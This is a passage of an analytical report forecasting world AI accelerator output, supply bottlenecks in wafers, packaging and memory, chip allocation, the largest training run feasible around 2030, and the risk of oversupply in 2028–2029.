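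AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100e. With a stock of about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, the world would pass 100 million in 2027 even if sales grew by only two thirds.

Forecasts based on TSMC leave out most Chinese chips. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. If these average 0.65 H100e each, as Huawei's chips do, they add up to 1.4 million H100e, under 5% of world output. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, reported that Chinese chipmakers aim to produce over 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, up from about 30,000 in 2025. Production would have to grow 75% a year for five years without the best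 lithography machines, so it is safer to treat the target as an ambition than as a forecast.

Many published forecasts count something other than accelerators. DIGITIMES's *Strong Momentum expected for Data Center AI Chip Packaging in 2025-2030* (2025) forecasts growth in data-centre AI chips from 30.5 million in 2024 to 53.4 million in 2030, only 10% a year, but its total includes processors and networking chips. Other forecasts count AI servers, and they differ widely. TrendForce expects 2.8 million in 2026, while a Taiwanese institute quoted by the Taipei Times (2026) expects 4.6 million.

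The total computing power of AI chips doubles every nine months, but the number of chips grows much more slowly. In July 2026, the *New York Times* applied the nine-month doubling time to the number of chips, reporting that the world's 20 million AI chips would become 200 million by the end of 2028 (Chip Briefing). A total of 200 million H100e by then is quite possible, but 200 million physical chips would require several times the output DIGITIMES expects.

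### Forecasts from spending

Converting spending into computing power requires a price per H100e. Accelerator sales in the third quarter of 2025 were about $51 billion for roughly 3.7 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's figures, or $13,700 per H100e averaged over GPUs and cheaper custom chips. Epoch says the performance per dollar of AI chips has historically risen about 30% a year. If that continues, the price will fall to about $8,400 in mid-2027 and $3,800 in mid-2030.

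The table uses the 2030 price to estimate output from three market forecasts. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) includes AI processors as well as accelerators. Another forecast is by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as reported by Deloitte. Nvidia's Colette Kress estimated in November 2025 that AI infrastructure would cost $3 to $4 trillion a year by the end of the decade, and the table assumes that half of this is spent on accelerators.

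| Forecast | Accelerator spending in 2030 | H100e sold in 2030 | Yearly growth from 13 million in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | $0.8 trillion | 210 million | 1.7-fold |
| AMD | $1 trillion | 260 million | 1.8-fold |
| Nvidia | $1.5–2 trillion | 390–520 million | 2.0- to 2.1-fold |

AMD and Nvidia sell accelerators and benefit when investors expect a large market. But the lowest forecast, from TechInsights, already looks too low. In January 2026 TechInsights expected the market to pass $500 billion in 2028. By the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone had reached an annual rate of $430 billion, including networking equipment.

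Revenue can also rise because prices rise. Gartner (2026) forecasts that DRAM revenue will grow 247% in 2026. If the industry ships 20% more bits, as Micron expected, the average price per bit almost triples. When accelerator makers pass on part of that cost, customers spend more without getting more computing power, so a top-down forecast without a correction for price increases is too high.

### Epoch AI's trends and the argument for a slowdown

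Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which cover different quantities or periods. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year. The computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An older estimate of 3.3-fold starts in 2022, so it includes the surge of 2023. After five years, growth at 3.3-fold a year would make output four times as high as growth at 2.5-fold. The 2.5-fold rate seems the better guide, because the 2023 surge was a one-off.

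In May 2026 Epoch AI also made a rough top-down forecast. The largest cloud companies were increasing capital spending by about 70% a year, and performance per dollar was growing 1.3-fold a year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives yearly growth of about 2.2-fold, and Epoch expected "2-3×".

In another 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argues that growth will slow because larger projects take longer. It estimates that a developer can buy tens of thousands of GPUs in about half a year, while a large data centre takes one to two years. Upgrading a chip plant takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between the decision and the result. Investors facing uncertain returns will want to see what one round earns before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. If OpenAI's computing hardware, then worth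 about $15 billion, had kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030. With the delays, Epoch expected this around 2035.

The slowdown had not begun by 2026, when OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing. Customers have also paid deposits on multi-year memory contracts, so at least some are not waiting to see results. Epoch lists other reasons the effect could be smaller. For example, SpaceXAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. The argument about chip plants is better supported, because it matches the construction times TSMC gives for its own plants. It applies mainly to output from 2028 onward, when the industry will need plants that nobody had started in 2025.

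### The year 2027 by both methods

For the bottom-up estimate, suppose TSMC makes 1.5 million N3 wafers in 2027, about 20% more than in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects AI chips to take 86% of them, and Dylan Patel puts Nvidia's share of the total at 70%. The table uses the earlier yields of 56 H100e per wafer for Rubin and 32 for the TPUv7. The Blackwell and Chinese figures are guesses.

| Accelerators | Calculation | Million H100e |
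|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.05 million wafers × 56 | 58.8 |
| Other N3 accelerators | 0.24 million wafers × 32 | 7.7 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 3 million GPUs × 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Chinese accelerators | 3.5 million chips × 0.65 | 2.3 |
| **Total** | | **76** |

This comes to about 17 million chips, well short of the 26 million that DIGITIMES expects. Either N3 output is larger than SemiAnalysis's figures imply, or many of the chips in DIGITIMES's forecast use older processes. Nine million more chips at about 2 H100e each would raise the total to around 95 million H100e.

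Packaging would not limit production. TSMC would package about 13 million of the 17 million chips, which takes 1.3 million wafers at ten per wafer, and a broker's forecast implies a supply of 1.9 million. Memory supply is tighter. The chips need about 3.8 billion gigabytes of HBM, which would take roughly 18% of the world's DRAM wafers, allowing for HBM4's larger dies. TrendForce expects HBM prices to surge in 2027, so memory makers may well not supply that much, in which case the figure of 76 million could be too high.

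For the top-down estimate, Epoch AI suggests AI capital spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The share that buys accelerators is probably about half. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data centre at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. If a site of that size and cost were full of Blackwells, it would hold 1.3 million H100e, and the GPUs at $15,000 per H100e would make up 57% of the total. Taking half,

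$1 trillion × 0.5 / $8,400 = 60 million H100e.

The bottom-up figure is about a quarter higher than this, and a lower chip price alone could explain the difference. At $8,400 per H100e, a Rubin would cost $74,000, compared with Epoch's estimate of $43,000 for a B300. If Nvidia charges about $58,000 instead, and other chips are cheaper in proportion, $500 billion would buy 76 million H100e. Nvidia sets its margin according to what customers will pay, so a price forecast depends partly on how severe the chip shortage is expected to be.

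The spending figure may also be too low. Nvidia forecast $130 billion of revenue for the quarter ending in January 2027, or $520 billion a year without further growth, though not all of it comes from accelerators. If customers spend $640 billion on accelerators in 2027, the two methods agree even at $8,400.

The easiest mistake is to count spending on buildings and networks as spending on chips. Dividing the whole trillion by the 2025 price makes this mistake and also ignores the fall in price. The two errors roughly cancel, so the result, 73 million H100e, is close to the bottom-up answer.

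Adding up announcements can count the same chips more than once. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has arranged financing for more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* lists 5 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, plus more than 5 for OpenAI. These also total more than 20 gigawatts and are presumably the same chips, which appear again in forecasts of TPU production and in TSMC's order book.

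Companies pay for buildings a year or more before they install the chips, so part of their 2027 spending is on buildings for chips to be installed in 2028. With the usual delay before installation, perhaps 50 million of the 76 million H100e would be running by the end of the year.

### Three growth rates to 2030

The next table is an extrapolation, not a published forecast. It starts with a stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and sales of 13 million that year, slightly above the 12 million in the earlier table of designers. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to 9.7 million for the first nine months, and spending in the last quarter suggests over 4 million more. Removing the Trainium2 chips that Epoch overcounted lowers the total to a little over 13 million.

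Each cell gives the year's output and then the stock at the end of the year, in millions of H100e.

| Year | 1.5-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 / 40 | 26 / 46 | 33 / 53 |
| 2027 | 29 / 69 | 52 / 98 | 81 / 134 |
| 2028 | 44 / 113 | 104 / 202 | 203 / 337 |
| 2029 | 66 / 178 | 208 / 410 | 508 / 845 |
| 2030 | 99 / 277 | 416 / 826 | 1,270 / 2,110 |

The stock at the end of 2030 is almost eight times as large in the last column as in the first. No chips are retired in this calculation, which matters most in the slow case, where old chips make up more of the stock.

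### What announced capacity can carry

The table below estimates what each rate would require in 2030. It assumes that computing power per wafer, for both logic and packaging, grows 20% a year from Rubin's level. It also assumes that chips still need 33 gigabytes of HBM per H100e and that a DRAM wafer supplies 1,000 gigabytes. The last column gives the supply for all uses.

| Needed in 2030 | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | Likely supply |
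|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | 0.9 million | 3.6 million | 11 million | 4.3–5.8 million |
| CoWoS wafers per month | 50,000 | 210,000 | 650,000 | 220,000–260,000 at end of 2028 |
| DRAM wafers | 3.3 million | 14 million | 42 million | about 30 million |

Growth of 2.5-fold a year until 2030 would require more logic wafers and memory than the world is likely to make. Even if computing power per wafer grew 45% a year, accelerators would need about 5 million logic wafers, nearly all of TSMC's leading-edge output. Memory would still be in short supply unless designers also cut the memory used per H100e by more than half.

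Accelerator output could just about double every year until 2030. The packaging capacity that brokers already expect for 2028 could support that growth. But accelerators would take 60% to 85% of TSMC's leading-edge wafers and almost half of the world's DRAM wafers, leaving far less for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. If output grew 1.5-fold a year instead, none of the inputs would limit it.

Output probably won't grow at a constant rate. Rubin's large improvement at 8-bit precision and the transfer of N3 wafers from phones to AI can raise output quickly through 2027, but the industry can't repeat either gain. After that, growth depends mostly on new plants and better designs. If TSMC's wafer capacity grows 11% to 24% a year and computing power per wafer grows 20%, output grows 33% to 49% a year. Memory is likely to be the main constraint until the new DRAM plants reach full output around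 2028, followed by logic wafers until 2030.

If 30 million H100e are sold in 2026 and 76 million in 2027, and sales then grow 1.35- to 1.5-fold a year, output in 2030 would be 190 to 260 million H100e, about half of what doubling every year would give. The stock at the end of 2029 matters more for a training run that starts in mid-2030. It would be 370 to 410 million H100e, at most 10% below the doubling case, because so much of the growth comes early.

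## 2030: The largest run that production could support

If accelerator sales double every year, designers will have sold about 410 million H100e by the end of 2029. One to two quarters later, when most of those chips are running, a developer that trained on 3% of them could perform about 1e29 FLOP, and one that trained on 25% could perform about 9e29 FLOP. The share of chips that one run can use is therefore at least as important as the number produced.

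The estimates assume a run of 130 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Each H100e then performs

2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 130 × 86,400 seconds = 9e21 FLOP.

The table multiplies this by the number of chips in the run, for three growth rates and three concurrent shares.

| Growth in sales | Stock at end of 2029 | 3% of the stock | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 180 million H100e | 4.9e28 | 1.6e29 | 4.0e29 |
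| 2-fold a year | 410 million H100e | 1.1e29 | 3.7e29 | 9.2e29 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 850 million H100e | 2.3e29 | 7.6e29 | 1.9e30 |

Hardware failures would reduce each figure by about 15%. The middle row deserves the most weight, because factory plans suggest a stock of 370 to 410 million H100e.

A 3% share is typical of the largest sites and runs of 2025. A developer would reach 10% if it had a fifth of the world's chips and put half of them on one run. The 25% share is close to the 26% that Epoch AI assumed in 2024, and the middle figure in that column, 9.2e29, almost matches Epoch's median of 9e29. Epoch's median implied a world stock of about 385 million H100e, so the expected stock has hardly changed since then, but a share that large now looks doubtful.

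If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, as in Epoch's trend, the largest run will reach 2e29 FLOP by 2030. That run would take 22 million H100e for 130 days, or 5.4% of the middle estimate of the stock, a somewhat larger share than the largest runs have used so far. If the trend starts from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025, it reaches 5e29 FLOP in mid-2030, and the run would need 14% of the stock.

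### How Nvidia and TSMC allocate supply

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in February 2024 that "we allocate fairly," according to Fortune (2024). When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him for details in April 2026, in *Jensen Huang*, he said that Nvidia serves orders in the sequence customers place them, but may move another customer ahead if a buyer's data centre isn't ready. He said it never sells to the highest bidder and doesn't raise a price it has already quoted.

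Under these rules, a developer that wants a large share has to order early and have buildings ready, because it can't get one by paying more at the last minute. Huang also said an order for $100 billion would be no problem. If chip prices keep falling at their historical rate, an H100e will cost about $5,000 in mid-2029, and $100 billion will buy 20 million of them, or 5% of the middle stock.

This is Huang's own account, and outsiders can't easily check it. According to Windows Central, rival chipmakers told the *Wall Street Journal* that customers feared punishment if they also bought elsewhere, though rivals have an interest in saying so. Huang left Nvidia in November 2026, so his rules may not last until 2029.

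Nvidia has a commercial interest in having many customers, since a few dominant buyers could demand lower prices or switch to their own chips. It has backed "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that several neoclouds would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that when Nvidia invests in one AI developer, it invests in all of them. Dylan Patel argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that Huang is funding neoclouds to create a "multipolar world".

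In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia said it expected neoclouds to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later, and customers other than the largest cloud companies to provide roughly half of its data-centre revenue. It had also begun to guarantee part of some neoclouds' income. Lenders usually want a neocloud to rent all its capacity to one customer on a long contract, and the guarantee lets the neocloud serve several customers instead.

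Large developers also rent from neoclouds, so chip use can stay concentrated even if ownership is spread across more companies. But a developer that rents from ten companies gets chips in many separate buildings, which makes it harder to use them together in a single training run.

TSMC traditionally plans its allocation from customers' yearly forecasts, according to Maruccia. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia and TSMC have no legal contract and settle matters by "rough justice". He presumably meant a long-term contract covering the whole relationship, since Nvidia reports very large purchase commitments to its suppliers. Tom's Hardware breaks down the $390 billion that Nvidia had committed by October 2026:

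| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate dates | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | from February 2029 | $26 billion |

Only 7% of the total applies to the period from February 2029, when factories would make about half of the stock available to a run in mid-2030. Much of that production therefore still seems open to whoever commits first. Memory may be the exception, since SK Hynix says its output is sold out through 2029.

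Nvidia is also reserving capacity at other suppliers. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more for packaging at SPIL. Kinsus, which makes the substrates under the packages, plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. These deals help Nvidia compete with other chip designers, but they don't determine which developer gets the finished chips.

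### What could raise one developer's share

Consolidation among developers is the most direct route to the 25% column. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing at their recent pace, together they would hold more than 80% of the world's stock of AI chips at some point in 2029. With 40% each, either could reach 25% by using a little over 60% of its chips for one run.

That growth probably can't last so long. Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers have absorbed the computing power others now use, they can keep quadrupling their own each year only if the whole industry's capital spending more than doubles annually. From perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending could grow that fast only if AI were already greatly speeding up economic growth.

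Contracts signed so far imply a smaller share. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems through 2030. They include 4.25 gigawatts at PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio, which Nvidia says could hold about 1.5 million GPUs of each generation. At that ratio, 12 gigawatts would power 4.2 million GPUs. If all were Rubins, they would equal 37 million H100e, or 9% of the middle stock. Broadcom's 5 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips could add about another 4% of the stock if they provide as much computing power per gigawatt as the Rubins.

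OpenAI would then have about 13% of the stock, close to its share at the end of 2025. The share could be higher, because OpenAI has time to sign more contracts and later GPUs will be faster than Rubin, or lower if some of the 12 gigawatts arrives after mid-2030. PORTS-Pike alone, filled with Rubins, would hold 13 million H100e, about 3% of the middle estimate of the stock. So one campus that OpenAI has already secured could support a run of 1e29 FLOP if it opens in time.

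A developer could also concentrate its purchases on the newest chips. When sales double every year, the latest year's sales make up about half the stock. Designers would sell 208 million of the 410 million H100e in 2029. Buying a fifth of that year's output would give the developer 10% of the stock, and buying half would give it 25%. Half of the output would cost about $500 billion at $5,000 per H100e.

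Apple took nearly all of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023, and Nvidia has reportedly secured most of the 2027 output. But Nvidia sells its chips to many customers, so its share of wafers doesn't give any one developer a similar share of accelerators. Google is in a better position because it designs chips and trains models.

A single developer can use much of a company's own chip line. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that all the growth in TPUs and Trainium came from Anthropic, though that is an exaggeration, since Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. TPUs made up 19% of the computing power sold in 2025. If Google held the same share of the total stock in 2029 and put half of its share on one run, the run would use almost 10% of the stock. Google would have to sell fewer TPUs to others, but it is currently moving toward selling more.

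A government could go further and make developers pool their chips. The five largest American developers used 38% of the world's operating chips at the end of 2025, so a training run on 65% of their combined chips would have used 25% of the world's total. So far, however, government demand seems to be spreading chips out. Nvidia reported that its sales for national AI projects, mostly through regional clouds, more than tripled in the year to July 2026.

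### What keeps chips out of a single run

Every other buyer's contract lowers the highest share a developer can reach. Amazon's cloud business, for example, is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and mid-2028, which would be almost 18 million H100e if all were Rubins. If the five largest developers raise their combined share to 60% by 2030 and divide it as they did in 2025, the largest would have 17% of the world's chips. A training run that used half of those would use 8.5% of the world's chips.

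Chips in a training run also can't serve paying customers. If rents fall from their 2025 contract rates as fast as chip prices have, an H100e will rent for about $0.40 an hour in 2030. At that rate, a 130-day run on 10% of the middle estimate of the stock would forgo $50 billion in rent, and a run on 25% would forgo almost $130 billion. A developer might accept that loss for a much better model, but it would also have to postpone most of its experiments.

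Part of any developer's stock is hard to use because older chips would slow down the rest of a synchronous run. Engineers have to give those chips less work or leave them out. In the middle case, chips sold in 2028 and 2029 make up 76% of the world's stock, and those sold in 2029 alone make up 51%. A developer whose chips have the same mix of ages can use about half of them if it trains only on those from 2029.

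The chips are also spread across different sites. Epoch AI lists 17 sites for Google, which would hold a total of about 6.5 million H100e in April 2028 if they all reach their planned sizes. The largest, Goodnight, would hold 31% of that total, so a run on half of Google's listed chips would need more than one site.

Sites that train one model together have to exchange gradients after each training step. For a model with 16 trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, Epoch AI calculates that sites arranged in a ring have to transmit the equivalent of two full copies. One large network switch carries 51.2 terabits a second, so each exchange takes

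2 × 1.6e13 × 8 bits / 5.12e13 bits per second = 5 seconds.

At that speed, the largest run possible in 300 days is 3e28 FLOP. Epoch expected developers to use many switches in parallel and estimated that links in 2030 would support runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. At the low end, the network would keep a run on 10% of the middle stock below its full size.

Given these limits, a share between 3% and 10% seems most likely, which gives 1e29 to 4e29 FLOP in the middle row. A 25% share would require both a much more concentrated industry and a developer willing to stop most of its other work for four months.

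### What 20% more of one input adds

More factory capacity raises the ceiling only if it increases the supply of the scarcest input. The table shows accelerator output in 2029, in millions of H100e, if planned output is 208 million and suppliers provide 20% more of one input. In the first three rows, the inputs that are not scarce have at least 20% to spare.

| Scarcest input | 20% more CoWoS | 20% more HBM | 20% more logic wafers |
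|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | 250 | 208 | 208 |
| HBM | 208 | 250 | 208 |
| Logic wafers | 208 | 208 | 250 |
| All three equally scarce | 208 | 208 | 208 |

In the last row, output rises only if suppliers expand all three inputs together. This may be the most realistic case for packaging and wafers. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that TSMC now expands CoWoS at the same pace as logic, so neither is likely to have much to spare. If the next scarcest input has 10% to spare, output stops rising at 229 million.

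Even when extra capacity relieves the input that limits production, it increases the run by a smaller percentage than the year's output. Raising 2029 output by 20%, from 208 to 250 million H100e, increases the stock by 10%, from 410 to 452 million, and the run in the middle of the grid from 3.7e29 to 4.1e29 FLOP. If suppliers also had the extra 20% in 2028, the stock would be 15% above 410 million and the run would reach 4.2e29 FLOP.

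When accelerators share production capacity with other products, expanding that capacity can raise accelerator output by a larger percentage than the expansion itself. Suppose accelerators use 70% of TSMC's leading-edge wafers. If TSMC expands total output by 20% and gives accelerators all the new wafers, they get 29% more. Similarly, if HBM takes 47% of the world's DRAM wafers, a 20% expansion of all DRAM could provide 43% more HBM if HBM got all the new wafers. Phone and PC makers would compete for those wafers, so the actual gain would be smaller.

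Designers can also make up for a memory shortage. If they cut memory from 33 to 27.5 gigabytes per H100e, the same HBM supports 20% more computing power.

Short-term changes can have little effect, as Nvidia's forecasts show. In August 2026 the company said customers' plans implied that its revenue would double in the next fiscal year, but that limited supply would hold growth to about 70%. Three months later it raised the forecast to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The higher growth rate adds 3% to the year's forecast revenue.

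### One fab opens two years late

Suppose a new N3 fab with a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month is due to open in January 2028 and reach full output a year later. It would make 150,000 wafers in 2028 and 300,000 in 2029. If each N3 wafer provides 56 H100e in 2026 and designs improve by 20% a year, the figure is 81 in 2028 and 97 in 2029. The fab's contribution by the end of 2029 is

150,000 × 81 + 300,000 × 97 = 41 million H100e,

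or 10% of the middle stock. A two-year delay loses all of it, and the run on 10% of the stock falls from 3.7e29 to 3.3e29 FLOP.

The loss is this large only if accelerators would have received every wafer and wafers limit output in both years. If memory is still the limit in 2028, only the loss in 2029 matters, and the stock falls by 7%. The loss is smaller still if AI companies outbid phone makers for wafers from other fabs.

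A fab's planned opening date matters as much as the length of the delay. A fab due to open in mid-2029 would make only about 37,500 wafers by the end of that year, so a two-year delay would reduce the stock by less than 1%.

Huang was more optimistic. He told Dwarkesh Patel that shortages of chips and packaging last two or three years at most, because suppliers can copy what they already know how to build. If he is right, fabs that TSMC starts building in 2027 could supply many of the chips for a run in mid-2030. They would supply few if a fab takes three to five years to reach full output, as TSMC's C.C. Wei estimates. Wei's estimate seems more reliable because his company builds the fabs.

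### Which assumptions matter most

The table ranks the assumptions by how much they change the result. The last column shows the ratio of the largest run to the smallest when one assumption varies and the others stay fixed.

| Assumption | Range | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent share | 3% to 25% | 8.3 |
| Growth in sales | 1.5- to 2.5-fold a year | 4.7 |
| Length of the run | 2 to 9 months | 4.5 |
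| Precision | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2 |
| Utilisation | 20% to 40% | 2 |
| Loss from failures | 5% to 30% | 1.4 |
| Delay between sale and operation | one or two quarters | 1.2 |
| One new N3 fab | on time or two years late | 1.1 |
| Scarcest input in 2029 | as planned or 20% more | 1.1 |

The two factory decisions come last because each affects only part of the supply for a year or two. The growth rate ranks much higher because it reflects all such decisions, as well as improvements in chip design.

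The factor of 4.5 for run length is somewhat too high, because a nine-month run that ends on the same date as a two-month run has to start seven months earlier. If the stock doubles every year, it is a third smaller at the earlier start, which lowers the factor to 3.

A developer can partly make up for using a smaller share of chips by training for longer. Training on 5% of a given stock for nine months performs about as many operations as training on 10% for 130 days, and it leaves more of the developer's chips available for customers and experiments.

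## 2027–2030: The risk that capacity outruns demand

The estimates for 2030 assume that customers will buy every accelerator the industry can make. Investors had begun to doubt this by November 2026. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix had fallen to about half their peaks just after both companies reported record profits, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. One worry was Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia on 12 November, but Nvidia soon reinstated him. Memory shares then rebounded, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Downgraded, Price Target Cut By Almost $1,000*. Investors' larger fear was that new plants would open just as AI companies slowed their spending.

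### Why shortages turn into gluts

A chip plant takes two to three years to build, so its owner has to base its size on a forecast of demand. In The Korea Times' *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (2026), Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis says memory is short because makers set today's output using forecasts from two years ago that were too low.

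Forecasts can also be too high. Suppose plants are full, demand has been growing 60% a year, and makers build for two more years of the same. Demand then grows only 20% a year. After two years utilisation is

1.2² / 1.6² = 1.44 / 2.56 = 56%.

Even if the makers stop building at that point, demand growing at 20% a year needs more than three years to fill the plants.

Orders are a poor guide to demand during a shortage. Suppose customers need 100 chips in total and makers can supply 80. If customers expect to receive 80% of what they order, they will order 125. Makers can then fill only 64% of orders, so customers order about 156 in the next round. They still need only 100, and will cancel the rest once supply catches up. In 1997 the management scholars Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described this as one cause of the "bullwhip effect", the tendency of orders to swing more than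 sales. One of their examples was a shortage of DRAM in the 1980s.

When capacity outruns demand, prices fall fast because a plant costs almost as much when idle as when running at full capacity. Makers keep selling as long as the price covers materials and power, even if it doesn't cover the cost of the plant.

### Two memory busts and a lull at TSMC

Memory makers' capacity outran demand twice in the five years before the AI boom. Cloud companies had bought more memory than they needed by late 2018, and sales of PCs and phones fell after the pandemic.

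| | 2018–2019 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price of a common 8-gigabit DRAM chip | from about $8 to under $3 | from about $4 in 2021 to $1.30 |
| SK Hynix's operating result | from a profit of 20.8 trillion won to 2.7 trillion | from a profit of 6.8 trillion won to a loss of 7.7 trillion |
| Micron's revenue, fiscal years | from $30.4 billion to $23.4 billion | from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion |

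Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won in 2023. Chipmakers have responded to downturns by investing less. SK Hynix cut its investment by about a quarter in 2019, and in October 2022 it announced a cut of more than half for 2023.

Handy thinks a new bust could take gross margins from over 80% to near zero in about two quarters. At an 80% margin, costs are a fifth of the price, so the price would have to fall by 80% to erase the margin. That would be unusually fast, since in each of the two earlier busts the price fell by about two thirds over more than a year. Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 3.7 times its 2025 average. If it returned to the 2025 level and costs stayed the same, an 80% margin would shrink to about 26%. Memory makers would still earn money on each chip, but they would have much less reason to build.

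TSMC had a milder version of the same problem. Its revenue fell about 9% in dollars in 2023, and its gross margin fell from about 60% to 54%. Maruccia recalls idle production lines after the pandemic surge. TSMC invested $167 billion from 2021 to 2025, including $101 billion in the last three years, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The other $66 billion works out to $33 billion a year for 2021 and 2022. Spending then fell to about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, just as orders for accelerators took off. A fab begun in 2023 would have reached full output between 2026 and 2028, so TSMC's caution after the glut probably made the 3-nanometre shortage worse.

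### The case that a glut is coming

AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026 and already took most of the operating profit of the largest cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. If spending grows 70% a year and profit grows 20%, the ratio of spending to profit rises 42% a year. The companies would soon have to borrow heavily or slow their spending growth. Goldman Sachs expects AI capital spending to peak as early as the first half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *SemiAnalysis示警 AI基建潮降溫...牽動台鏈*.

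On 13 November 2026 SemiAnalysis cut its accelerator spending forecasts by 28% for 2028, 41% for 2029 and 40% for 2030. It cited slower revenue growth at the leading AI developers, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). It also cut its forecast of HBM demand in 2028 by about 30%.

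The smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, look weakest. The research firm Gartner expects 80% of them to fail or find a buyer in the coming years, according to onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026). Samsung's Kim Yong-kwan responded to such worries by saying that neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market.

If demand for accelerators falls, packaging lines and HBM have few other customers. Memory makers can switch the wafers back to ordinary DRAM, but that would extend the oversupply to that market. If HBM takes 20% of the world's DRAM wafers and demand for it falls 30%, the freed wafers, 6% of the total, would raise the supply of ordinary DRAM by 7.5%. BNP Paribas expects phone and PC sales to fall in 2026 and 2027, so phone and PC makers might not want the extra DRAM.

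Logic wafers are more flexible, because TSMC can sell them to phone and PC chip designers and can move some capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. But this flexibility helps less as AI's share grows. In 2025 accelerators used 12% of leading-edge wafers. If 30% of that demand had vanished, other customers would have had to buy only about 4% more to fill the gap. If AI chips take 86% of N3 in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expected in March, the same 30% fall would free 26% of all N3 wafers. Other customers, with 14%, would have to almost triple their purchases.

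### The case that demand will hold

Even in SemiAnalysis's lower forecasts, spending on accelerators rises from $627 billion in 2027 to $758 billion in 2028, $796 billion in 2029 and $923 billion in 2030. If performance per dollar keeps improving 30% a year, customers would buy about 57% more computing power in 2028 and 37% more in 2029. Factory plans suggest that output could grow 33% to 49% a year then, so the lower spending would still pay for roughly everything the factories can make.

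*SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes the cut mainly to falling prices. SemiAnalysis lowered the total silicon area in accelerators shipped from 2026 to 2030 by only 17%. The forecast may not be very stable, since SemiAnalysis had published the previous version 11 days earlier. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, questioned whether demand could have changed so much in that time. He considers plans for 2027 and most of 2028 largely settled and those for 2029 onward still negotiable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*.

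Long contracts are new to the memory business. By October, SK Hynix had agreements of up to five years with 14 major customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). The contracts set a range within which prices can move, and customers pay deposits. Hsiao concludes that contracts are replacing the boom-and-bust pattern, at least for now (*SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, 2026).

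It is hard to know how firm these contracts are because Samsung and SK Hynix don't publish the terms. Both state in their quarterly reports that volumes and delivery dates can change with customers' demand. Nvidia has told regulators that it can cancel or reschedule some of its supply commitments before it places formal orders. A customer that backs out may lose its deposit and its place in the queue, but the place matters only during a shortage.

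Contracts also depend on customers' ability to pay. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, and it spent $9.9 billion on computing. Anthropic can meet these commitments if it keeps growing quickly. If it doesn't, its suppliers will have built more capacity than there is demand for.

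A serious glut before 2028 seems unlikely, because the shortage is severe and there are few new plants. The risk is much greater in 2028 and 2029, when many of the new plants reach full output and customers have made fewer firm commitments.

### What the chip makers say

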